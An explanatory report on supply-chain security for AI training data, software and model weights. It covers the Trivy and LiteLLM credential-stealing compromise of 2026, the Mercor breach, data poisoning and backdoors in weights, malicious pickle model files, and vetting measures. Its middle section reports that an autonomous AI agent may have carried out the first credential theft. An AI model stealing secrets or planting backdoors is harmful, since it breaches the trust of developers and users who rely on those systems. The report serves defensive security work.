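# Supply-chain security and third-party audits for AI training data and model components

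## What goes into training a model and who supplies it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves and which a computer adjusts during training. Few developers make everything they need to train one. They download archives of web pages, buy datasets, install software that strangers maintain, rent computers, and often start from a model that another organisation has trained. A model's supply chain is everything from outside suppliers that goes into building it, and the steps by which it reaches the developer. Any component (a dataset, software package, pretrained model or tool that a developer takes from someone else) can bring malicious code or corrupted data into the training pipeline, the sequence of programs and machines that turns collected data into a trained model.

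Supply-chain security means keeping such material out and limiting the damage when some gets in. Developers check components themselves, and they sometimes ask independent auditors to examine how well they or their suppliers do it. What each check proves, and what could still be wrong after it passes, depend a good deal on who supplies what.

### Following one model

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, is unusually open about its suppliers. It released the training data, code and intermediate versions for its Olmo 3 language models, along with the finished weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights.

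The first step was to collect the pretraining data, about 5.9 trillion tokens from six sources. Tokens are the word fragments a language model takes as input.

| Material | Share of tokens | Route to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | Common Crawl, partly through DCLM, a project that had already extracted the text |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | The institute's own web crawler |
| Program code | 6.89% | GitHub, then The Stack v2, then Stack-Edu |
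| Mathematical web pages | 2.56% | Common Crawl, then FineMath |
| Preprints with their LaTeX source | 0.86% | A preprint server, then RedPajama, then Proof-Pile-2 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | The institute's earlier Dolma dataset |

The last column matters most for security. A program on GitHub passed through two other projects before it reached the institute, and either could have dropped, changed or added something. The main supplier, Common Crawl, is a small nonprofit whose free archive of web pages goes back to 2008 and exceeds 9.5 petabytes, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024). Common Crawl only copies these pages, which in effect anyone with a website can write.

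The institute began preprocessing with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English reduced them to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Some of the filters were outside components. A ready-made classifier identified the language of each page, and two of Google's Gemma models flagged PDFs that held private information. The institute designed these steps to remove junk, so a fluent, well-formatted page with a planted falsehood could pass.

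The next stage was pretraining, the long process in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. In one follow-up stage, the institute trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected material. More than half of it was synthetic, meaning other models had written or rewritten it. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, rewrote mathematical web pages. The companies that make such models therefore become suppliers of training data.

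Commercial developers work at a larger scale. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas and gave other models a significant part in supervising the run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Developers without such a site rent machines from cloud providers, whose staff and software control the disks and networks that store and carry the data and weights. The chips and their firmware have their own supply chain, and checks on software and data could miss a fault in them.

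A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning teaches it to, using labelled examples that contain either a request with a good answer or two answers and a verdict on which is better. Many developers pay data contractors, firms that recruit people to write and rate answers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5, which mentions both outside partners and "human trainers and researchers" as sources. The Allen Institute relied mainly on other companies' models. Most of the answers in the institute's roughly 2.25 million fine-tuning examples came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek R1 supplied others. For the comparisons, it took the better answer from a large Qwen 3 model and the worse one from a tiny model of the same family. It also used the open-source tool mergekit to average the weights of two separately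 fine-tuned versions before a last stage of training that rewarded correct answers.

Finished weights like these usually go to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face from which others download them. Most developers start there. The software researchers Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that few organisations do pretraining because it costs so much. The rest adapt somebody else's model and inherit all of its suppliers.

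Nobody outside the leading companies could write the same account of their models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for these summaries. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face. It also reports private datasets from third parties "covering diverse domains and content types", without naming any. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl and describes the other public datasets only by type. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries from A+ to F. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* covers 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appear to need one but for which the lab found none.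 Both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra received a D+ for usefulness. The grades measure disclosure, and outsiders cannot tell from the summaries how carefully a company vets its unnamed suppliers.

### The software underneath

Each of these steps runs on software, most of which the developer did not write. Developers install it from public package registries such as PyPI, which hosts Python packages. Each package depends on others, which have their own dependencies, and the installer fetches them all.

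To measure how much software an AI system depends on, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that together fill every role in such a system, from gathering data to serving users. They used a language model to generate candidates for each role and kept a project only if a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and the total rises to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. Of the roughly 392 million lines of code in the stack, 82.6 million belong to the chosen projects and 309 million, nearly four times as many, belong to their dependencies.

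This stack may not match what any actual laboratory runs. It includes software for deploying models, so a pipeline that only trains them would be smaller. However, the total leaves out some code because the researchers did not trace the onward dependencies of C and C++ code or include links that package managers do not record, such as the one between a training job and its graphics driver. The total is therefore a rough indication of scale. The distribution of the code is more informative. Of the 82.6 million chosen lines, 51 million belong to shared infrastructure, the tools that package, build, deploy and monitor everything else. A bad component there can affect data collection, training and deployment at once. Attackers used a build system of this kind to compromise LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in March 2026.

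### Why weights are harder to check than code

Ordinary software has sprawling dependencies too, but AI systems also include what Cesarano and Monperrus call *trained artifacts*, which they distinguish from *symbolic artifacts*. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts and configuration files, specify behaviour in explicit instructions, so someone can work out what they will do by reading them or regenerating them from their source. Trained artifacts are weights and whatever developers derive from weights, including merged and compressed models. Their behaviour depends on data, the training procedure and some chance, and inspecting the numbers is not enough to reveal it.

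One standard security check, reading the code, is less useful for models. A reviewer can open a suspicious software package and look for an instruction that sends passwords to a stranger, but a backdoor in a model is stored in billions of numbers that look like any other model's.

The other is rebuilding. With a reproducible build, an independent party compiles the same source code in the same environment and obtains an identical file, down to the last bit. Comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file, then exposes tampering. Training is not reproducible in this way. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ in its final digits from a + (b + c), and processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order. These small differences compound over millions of steps. Two untampered runs of the same procedure on the same machines therefore produce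 different weights, so a mismatch does not show tampering.

If a downloaded model's hash matches the one the supplier published, the file is the supplier's. But the hashes would still match if an intruder had corrupted the supplier's training run.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Nobody reads 392 million lines of code, so "readable" code is code that somebody could read if they had a reason to. Some steps that handle data and weights, such as converting a model to another file format, typically give the same output every time, so hashes work well for checking them. Datasets don't fit clearly into either category. Anyone can read a single document, but Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 3.87 billion of them, which would take more than 120 years to read at one per second. Even someone who read them all would not know what the model had learned from them.

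### What can go wrong

Malicious code is the harm software developers already know. Installing a package, or opening a model file in certain formats, runs the code inside it on the developer's machine, usually with all the developer's permissions.

Corrupted data can harm a model without executing any code. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The result may be a general error or bias, or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Experimenters have planted backdoors with as few as 250 poisoned documents, a tiny number compared with the billions in a training set.

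Someone can also alter the weights. Before delivery, a dishonest supplier, or an intruder in an honest supplier's computers, can train a hidden behaviour into the model. After delivery, an attacker can replace the file on a hub or in the developer's storage. Legitimate changes make tampering harder to spot. For example, many users run a compressed version of a model, with its weights rounded to fewer digits, and the compressed file often has the same name as the original but behaves slightly differently.

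These harms can lead to one another, since malicious code on a training machine may be able to rewrite the data or weights stored there. The code may also steal secrets, such as passwords, access keys or the weights themselves. Theft breaches the developer's confidentiality but, unlike tampering, does not change the model.

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) divides AI-related data into seven components, including training data, testing data and weights, and compares the risks to each with established security practice. Encryption, access controls and continuous monitoring address many of these risks, including theft, but Sherman finds them inadequate against poisoned training data and backdoors. Access controls prevent outsiders from reaching stored data, but they don't prevent a developer from collecting a poisoned web page along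 with other pages.

Theft can still lead to tampering. An attacker who steals a key may gain access to the account from which a company publishes its models. After a break-in, a developer therefore has to find out both what the attacker took and what they changed, since ruling out one doesn't rule out the other.

### Vetting, provenance, isolation and audit

Vetting means checking a component for problems before it enters the pipeline. Sherman would extend the check to the component's source, under the motto "Know Your Supplier." For a dataset on a university's website, this would mean finding out whether the university made it or whether anybody can upload files there. Ettinger and colleagues did some narrower vetting for Olmo 3, using two outside models. QwQ-32B wrote programs, GPT-4.1 generated tests for them, and the team kept the programs that passed. Passing showed that a program gave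 the right outputs on those tests, but not what it would do with other inputs.

Provenance is the record of where a component came from and what has happened to it since. It is used to check whether the component is what the supplier says it is and was made the way the supplier says. These records can be quite complete for software, but they still have gaps for model weights. Even a complete record doesn't rule out bad data, which can be processed exactly as the supplier says.

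With isolation, the developer works on machines with blocked or tightly limited connections to the internet and other systems. This limits what an attack can reach if it gets in. Its great advantage is that it can help even when nobody recognises the attack. For example, it can stop a malicious package from sending stolen keys to an attacker. It does little about a poisoned dataset, because the model still trains on that data.

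In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the developer and the supplier checks whether stated criteria are met. The audit's value depends heavily on those criteria. For example, an auditor checking how a data supplier controls access to its servers can correctly pass the supplier without opening any of its datasets.

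## How malicious code gets in through packages and model files

A malicious component does harm only when a computer runs the code inside it, which can happen well before the developer begins to use the component. A later check may still find the code, but by then the attacker may already have the developer's passwords.

### When a component's code runs

Malicious code in a package can first run during installation. Some Python packages arrive as source code with a setup script, which the installer (usually pip) runs to prepare the package. The package's author can put any commands in that script. Other packages arrive ready-made, and pip only copies their files into place.

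Code in those files can still run when a program imports the package, because Python then runs the package's opening code. Packages import one another, so a researcher who imports a familiar training library may also run code from dozens of packages they have never heard of.

An installed package can run code even in programs that never import it. Whenever Python starts, it reads any .pth files in the folder where it keeps installed packages. Most of these files only tell Python where to find more packages, but Python executes certain lines in them as code. A package that includes such a file can therefore run code at the start of every Python program that uses the folder. Python's maintainers had acknowledged this risk but not removed it by March 2026, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

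A build pipeline is an automated system that tests, assembles and publishes software. Each time a programmer submits a change, the pipeline typically installs and runs tools and packages, usually with nobody watching. To publish the result, it also needs credentials, such as a token, which is a string of characters that lets a program into an account. An attacker whose code runs in the pipeline may be able to copy the token and release software in the project's name.

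Model files can run code when a program loads them, usually because they use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects from memory to a file. Some objects are too complicated to store as plain data, so a pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. Some instructions supply a number or a piece of text. Others tell Python to call a named function, often one that creates the kind of object being rebuilt. In an ordinary model file, these functions build arrays of numbers. By default, Python does not restrict which functions a file can name, so a malicious file can name one that passes commands to the operating system.

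PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has long saved them with pickle. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and a description of their layout. A pickle file can contain malicious code alongside a complete, working model, so the person who loads it may notice nothing. A file without malicious code can still have a backdoor in its weights.

### Malicious models on public hubs

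In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. One of them opened a connection that let someone elsewhere control the machine that loaded it. Security researchers may have uploaded some of the files as tests.

Later counts are far larger, but they measure something different. Protect AI, a company that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had examined 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories. It listed 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A suspicious issue may be no more than a call to a function that an attacker could also use, so the 51,700 models can't be counted as attacks. Neither this count nor the earlier one measures how many people loaded the files or what they lost. The evidence of damage is much better for a software package that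 attackers compromised in 2026.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM, an open-source library for calling language models, gets about 15 to 20 million installs a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP, which had got in through a security tool, published two versions that stole passwords and keys.

The tool was Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Many projects run it in their build pipelines. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's own pipeline and stole a token with extensive rights. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers still had access.

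They used it on 19 March to publish a malicious release of Trivy, version 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build pipelines. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to a particular copy of the code. Anyone with enough access can point it at a different copy, so projects that had requested the same version for years received new code without changing anything themselves. The malicious code ran first and the genuine scan followed, so users saw the results they expected.

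An AI agent may have made the first theft. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and says TeamPCP only later used the access that survived. Snyk, however, describes the agent as one of TeamPCP's tools.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, identifies three weaknesses that let attackers exploit the check. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to one exact version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets included long-lived tokens, which kept working until somebody cancelled them. The compromised scanner gave the attackers access to the tokens, including the one for publishing on PyPI.

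Snyk dates this theft to 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. An earlier date seems more likely, because Aqua Security had withdrawn the malicious scanner release by the night of 19 March.

The published accounts also disagree about the next step. The security company CloudSEK (2026) wrote that LiteLLM's pipeline built and published the malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) points instead to a direct upload that bypassed the pipeline, and the other evidence supports this. The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), describes a stolen token followed by an upload, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* notes that neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public code. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that its evidence covered how the attackers got the credential, while the other accounts covered how they used it.

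LiteLLM's public source code was clean throughout, so someone who read every line on GitHub before installing the package could still have installed the malware from PyPI. Comparing the published package with the public code would have exposed the difference. LiteLLM later made this comparison for its earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, and found that the packages matched the code.

### What the two versions did

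The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code ran when a program imported LiteLLM's server component. Thirteen minutes later, they uploaded version 1.82.8, which added a .pth file that ran the malicious code whenever Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM.

Both versions searched the machine for cloud passwords, database passwords, keys for logging in to other computers, and similar secrets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to servers the attackers controlled. They could also install a program that checked every five minutes for new code to download and run, so deleting LiteLLM was not enough to clean an infected machine.

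Many of the people at risk had never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch, an AI company whose engineer discovered the malware, found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. A fresh install of any of those packages that morning could have brought in the malware.

The engineer, Callum McMahon, came across it this way while testing a code editor plugin whose dependencies included LiteLLM. According to Snyk, the malware started a second Python process, which read the .pth file and started another, and so on until his computer ran out of memory. The attackers had not intended this, and without their mistake the theft could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

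They also tried to suppress the discovery. About an hour after McMahon reported the problem on LiteLLM's public GitHub page, 73 accounts posted 88 comments there in 102 seconds, burying the discussion. The attackers then used the LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the report. For a while, users who checked the page could have found the warning marked "not planned".

A standard integrity check, in which pip compares a downloaded file's hash with the expected one, would not have stopped the installation. The attackers had published the files with LiteLLM's genuine credentials, so the hashes were correct, as Snyk points out. Users who had already pinned an older version were safe because their installers did not download the new one. LiteLLM says its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected because it pins its dependencies.

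### How long the malware was available

Published accounts disagree on how long the malware was available, which matters to anyone checking whether they installed it. LiteLLM estimates about 40 minutes. FutureSearch says 46 minutes, ending at 11:25 UTC, when it says PyPI quarantined the package to stop further downloads. Snyk says the quarantine came at about 13:38, roughly three hours after the first upload.

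The best figure for the length of the exposure is 2 hours and 32 minutes, because it comes from PyPI, which imposed the quarantine. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and acted 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The shorter figures are also hard to reconcile with McMahon's public report, which he opened at 11:48, more than 20 minutes after the supposed quarantine. A company that checked its records for only the first 40 minutes after the upload would have missed most of the exposure. Despite its own estimate, LiteLLM sensibly tells users to suspect any installation up to 16:00.

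PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, whereas FutureSearch's total of 46,996 covers only a 46-minute window. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time had no pinned version and took the newest release. The number of victims is probably much lower than the number of downloads, because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly and the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported the affected part.

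*Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiteLLM replaced its credentials and began splitting its pipeline into isolated environments, but attackers compromised its release pipeline again on 21 October.

### Mercor and its customers

The breach that most concerned AI laboratories was at Mercor, a contractor that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

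Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These figures come from court filings and the hackers, so they may not be accurate. A lawsuit against Mercor alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

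It is also unclear how the LiteLLM malware led to the theft. Nolan could not establish how Lapsus$ got the data, and Mercor did not answer specific questions about the gang's claims. The obvious explanation is that stolen credentials gave access to Mercor's other systems.

The laboratories had reason to worry about their training methods as well as personal data. A contractor may know how its customers select data, what they tell the people who label it, and which abilities they want to improve. Mercor worked for several competitors, so a single breach could have exposed the methods of all of them. The Next Web, citing WIRED, reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. Anthropic had made no public comment by early April, and Google was reportedly assessing what the breach had exposed.

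Mercor's investors seem to have been less alarmed. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, although it had lost Meta's business because of the breach.

### How many organisations the attackers reached

In August 2026 CloudSEK published a much larger estimate, that more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines were potentially exposed. It based this on files from confidential sources that the attackers had apparently captured. CloudSEK sells security services, and its report advertises a product for monitoring this kind of exposure. The files may well be genuine, but the headline figures are easy to misread.

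CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the 434,000 figure counts captured files and individual transfers of stolen data, and that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a job. A single pipeline that ran many times could therefore be counted many times.

The 2,500 organisations are not a count of confirmed victims either. CloudSEK labels a match "high confidence" when it is confident about whose system a file came from. It has not established that anyone used a stolen credential or, in some cases, that any credential was stolen. Volkswagen's high-confidence entry, for example, lists 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets.

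Most of the organisations were probably exposed by running the compromised Trivy scanner, not through LiteLLM. SOCRadar, another security vendor, examined 2,188 of the organisations' records and found that 95% showed signs of data collection before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions first appeared. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. A company that checked only for LiteLLM could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

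The evidence is firmer for a few cases. Checkmarx, which also makes security tools, said that attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its code repositories and publish malicious software. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account, from which the attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. Datadog Security Labs reported that the campaign also reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, on 27 March.

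### Whether anyone altered a model

The accounts of these attacks describe attackers stealing credentials and data, and using what they stole to publish malicious software. None describes altered training data or weights. Theft was not always the aim. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition, and used it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, but they did not alter the models either.

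Mercor is the closest case because it sells training data. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach may have compromised datasets used by some of its customers. Even if it did, that would be theft rather than tampering, and the laboratories were investigating a loss of secrecy. SOCRadar also names Mistral AI, a French model developer, among the campaign's later targets, which suggests that contractors were not the attackers' only route to laboratories.

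SOCRadar found keys to Amazon's cloud service from 321 organisations in the captured files, along with private keys from 481. If one of those keys gave write access to the storage where a developer kept training data, its holder could have changed the data. However, stolen credentials are easier to make money from than altered training data. SOCRadar saw a broker offering data stolen in the campaign for sale on Telegram, and in July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original attack.

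Tampering would also be harder to notice. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because it crashed his computer, but a few hundred altered documents in a training set wouldn't cause a crash, and an investigator looking for stolen keys and suspicious connections could easily miss them. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that these attackers mainly wanted credentials and data, but much weaker evidence that nobody has altered a model.

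## Vetting software and model files before use

The LiteLLM malware spread quickly because many machines downloaded the newest release and ran it before anyone had examined it. Vetting puts checks between the public registry and those machines. Thorough vetting has seven steps, and a component that passes one may still fail another.

| Step | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
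| List every component | Nothing directly, but it shows where a bad component is in use | Anything that nobody has yet identified as bad |
| Pin each one by hash | A file that someone changes after the team chose it | A file that was malicious from the start |
| Fetch only from an internal mirror | Unplanned downloads from the internet | Malware that the team copied into the mirror |
| Wait some days before accepting a release | Malicious releases that others discover quickly | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
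| Scan | Code that resembles known attacks | Unfamiliar or disguised code, and backdoors in weights |
| Test in a sandbox | Code that does something harmful during the test | Code that waits for other conditions, and most backdoors |
| Approve | Components that skipped the other steps | Anything the other steps missed |

### Listing every component

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. For ordinary software, it gives each package's name, version, supplier and licence, and often its hash. It is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. On 24 March, a company with an up-to-date list could have searched it for the two malicious LiteLLM versions. The search would also have found the machines where LiteLLM was installed only because another package depended on it.

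Teams sometimes need to check whether they installed a vulnerable package years earlier. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, reports a median of about 71 months between the release of a vulnerable version and the publication of the vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities are ordinary programming mistakes, but attackers can exploit them. Teams should therefore keep their old lists of installed software, because a newly published flaw may have affected the machines that trained a model still in use.

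Models also depend on datasets and on other models, and two standards now have fields for these. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, added an AI profile and a Dataset profile in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open working group considered 103 fields and kept 36. The AI profile covers a model's identity, version, licence, architecture, training data, test results and known limitations. The Dataset profile covers where the data came from, who supplied it, how it was collected and processed, and whether it contains sensitive information. Only five of the AI fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory, because the group wanted a minimum that real projects could meet.

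The other standard is CycloneDX, from the software security nonprofit OWASP. Its version for AI, the machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM), holds similar information: the model's identity and licence, a description of its parameters, tests and limitations, and links to its datasets and source code.

In practice, many of these fields are empty. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the compulsory fields, but the fields for limitations and safety risks were often missing or lacked detail. The tool collects what publishers have written about their models, so it cannot detect datasets they left out or check whether their statements are true. Most mainstream training platforms cannot verify which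 data and code went into a model, according to *AIBoMGen* (2026).

The standards may also lack fields for security test results. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) proposes fields for such evidence, including the results of attempts to make a model break its rules, and reports that they overlap minimally with CycloneDX 1.6.

A complete and accurate list of components doesn't show that they are harmless. For example, a list could have given the correct supplier and hash for LiteLLM 1.82.8 even though that package was malware.

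### Pinning and mirrors

Pinning fixes a component to one exact version, ideally by its hash. If the hash is pinned, the installer rejects any file that doesn't match it. This stops an attacker from swapping the file later, but it offers no protection if the first file was bad. A team that updated its pins on the morning of 24 March could have recorded the hash of the malware.

Pinning a package by version number alone is weaker than pinning it by hash. One release on PyPI can contain several files, for different operating systems and versions of Python. For a long time, maintainers could add files to an old release, so someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file under a version number that users had trusted for years. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). Pinning by hash also protects users from files added within those 14 days.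 PyPI warns that pip freeze, a command many developers use to record their packages, saves names and versions but no hashes.

Build tools need pins too. A version tag is not enough, because attackers can move it to different code, as they did with Trivy's. PyPI recommends the commit hash instead, which identifies one particular copy of the code. The same applies to model hubs, where a model's name usually leads to whatever files its owner uploaded last.

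A mirror is a server inside the organisation that holds copies of packages and models. If the training machines can download only from the mirror, they can't install a new dependency until someone adds it there. The protection depends on how files get into the mirror, because one that automatically copies every new release from PyPI will also copy the malicious ones.

Mirrors can also keep malware after the registry has deleted it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on the major public mirrors of PyPI. A company's own mirror can have the same problem, so the company has to remove packages from it when the registry withdraws them.

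### Waiting before accepting a release

Pins have to change eventually, because old software accumulates known flaws. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes these updates safer. The team ignores each new release until it has been public for a set number of days, which gives other people time to find anything malicious in it.

There is fairly good evidence for waiting before installing new package releases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

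In an earlier, less favourable count by the security engineer William Woodruff, eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Both counts include only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote about, which probably makes waiting look more effective than it is. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud passwords and was downloaded 37,100 times. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, longer than any practical waiting period.

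Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, has by default waited three days after a new version is released before proposing it (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). When the wait was still optional, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had used it (*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, 2026). Seven days was the most common wait, used in 64.3% of the configurations that set a general delay.

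A delay setting in a file doesn't prove that the tool applies the delay. One project in that study had misnamed the setting, so its file appeared to require a four-day delay while Dependabot applied none. Some tools also don't strictly enforce the delay. Santos-Grueiro notes that version 11 of pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, waits one day by default but installs a release less than a day old if no older one fits the request.

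### An example with pinned versions and a seven-day wait

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. If a team had pinned an older version by hash and accepted new releases only after seven days, its machines would have kept installing the older version, and its update tool could not have proposed 1.82.7 until 10:39 UTC on 31 March.

PyPI blocked the malicious versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first upload, so by 31 March they would have been unavailable for almost a week. The team would have avoided them without knowing about the malware. A three-hour wait would have been enough for LiteLLM, but not for telnyx, the other Python package in the campaign. Its malicious release was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

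The same rule also delays repairs. Suppose that on 1 April the maintainers of another package fix a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the team's servers. The team keeps the flawed version until 8 April. That week is dangerous because attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw.

Teams that wait before adopting new releases usually exempt security fixes. Dependabot proposes these fixes immediately, and PyPI advises teams that use a waiting period to also scan for known vulnerabilities, so that they notice when they need a fix. But an automatic exemption works only if a published advisory identifies the release as a fix, so fixes that maintainers don't announce are still delayed. Exempted releases also lose the protection of the wait, so they deserve closer scrutiny in the other checks.

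*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that waiting works because other people install the release first and suffer the consequences. The LiteLLM compromise partly supports this, since Callum McMahon found the malware only after installing it and would have found it a week later if everyone had waited a week.

However, scanners can detect malicious packages during the waiting period whether or not anyone installs them. In a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages from PyPI, the scanner in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, with about two false alarms a day for people to check. A waiting period would therefore lose some, but not all, of its value if everyone observed it.

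Waiting a few days makes little difference against some attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* lists dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer, and compromised build systems.

### Model formats that hold only numbers

A model file in pickle format can make Python call a function when it is loaded. A team can remove this risk by choosing a format that stores only data, such as safetensors or GGUF, which is popular for compressed language models. A safetensors file begins with a table that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each array of weights, followed by the weights themselves. To load the model, a program reads the table and copies the numbers into memory.

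Pickle is still in use, however. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

If a model comes only as a pickle, the team can use a restricted loader, which only calls functions on an approved list. PyTorch has one, called weights-only loading. Such a loader can also block harmless models that need unusual functions. PickleBall, a research tool that builds a separate list for each software library, blocked all 84 malicious models in a test but also 51 of 252 harmless ones. The team can instead convert the pickle to safetensors. Conversion normally means loading the pickle once, so the team should do it on an isolated machine.

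None of this removes a backdoor from the weights. Conversion copies the numbers exactly, so the backdoor remains. The new format only limits what the file can do to the computer that loads it.

Safetensors also protects only the file that uses it. A repository with safetensors weights may still contain malicious Python scripts.

### What scanners find and miss

A model scanner reads a file without loading it and looks for signs of malicious code. Most check the functions named in the file against a list of dangerous or permitted ones. Two studies from 2026 tested the main free scanners. Qin and colleagues used a benchmark of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, used several collections, including 41 malicious models they found on Hugging Face. The first two columns of results below come from the benchmark, and the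 last column comes from those 41 models.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious Hugging Face models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 56% |
| Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 93% |

PickleScan's perfect score in the first column is misleading because Qin and colleagues calculated the rates only for files that a scanner could process. Seven malicious files had unusual packaging that none of these three scanners could process, and ModelScan failed to process about a fifth of the whole benchmark. A team that treats "no result" as a pass would let in any malicious file its scanner couldn't process.

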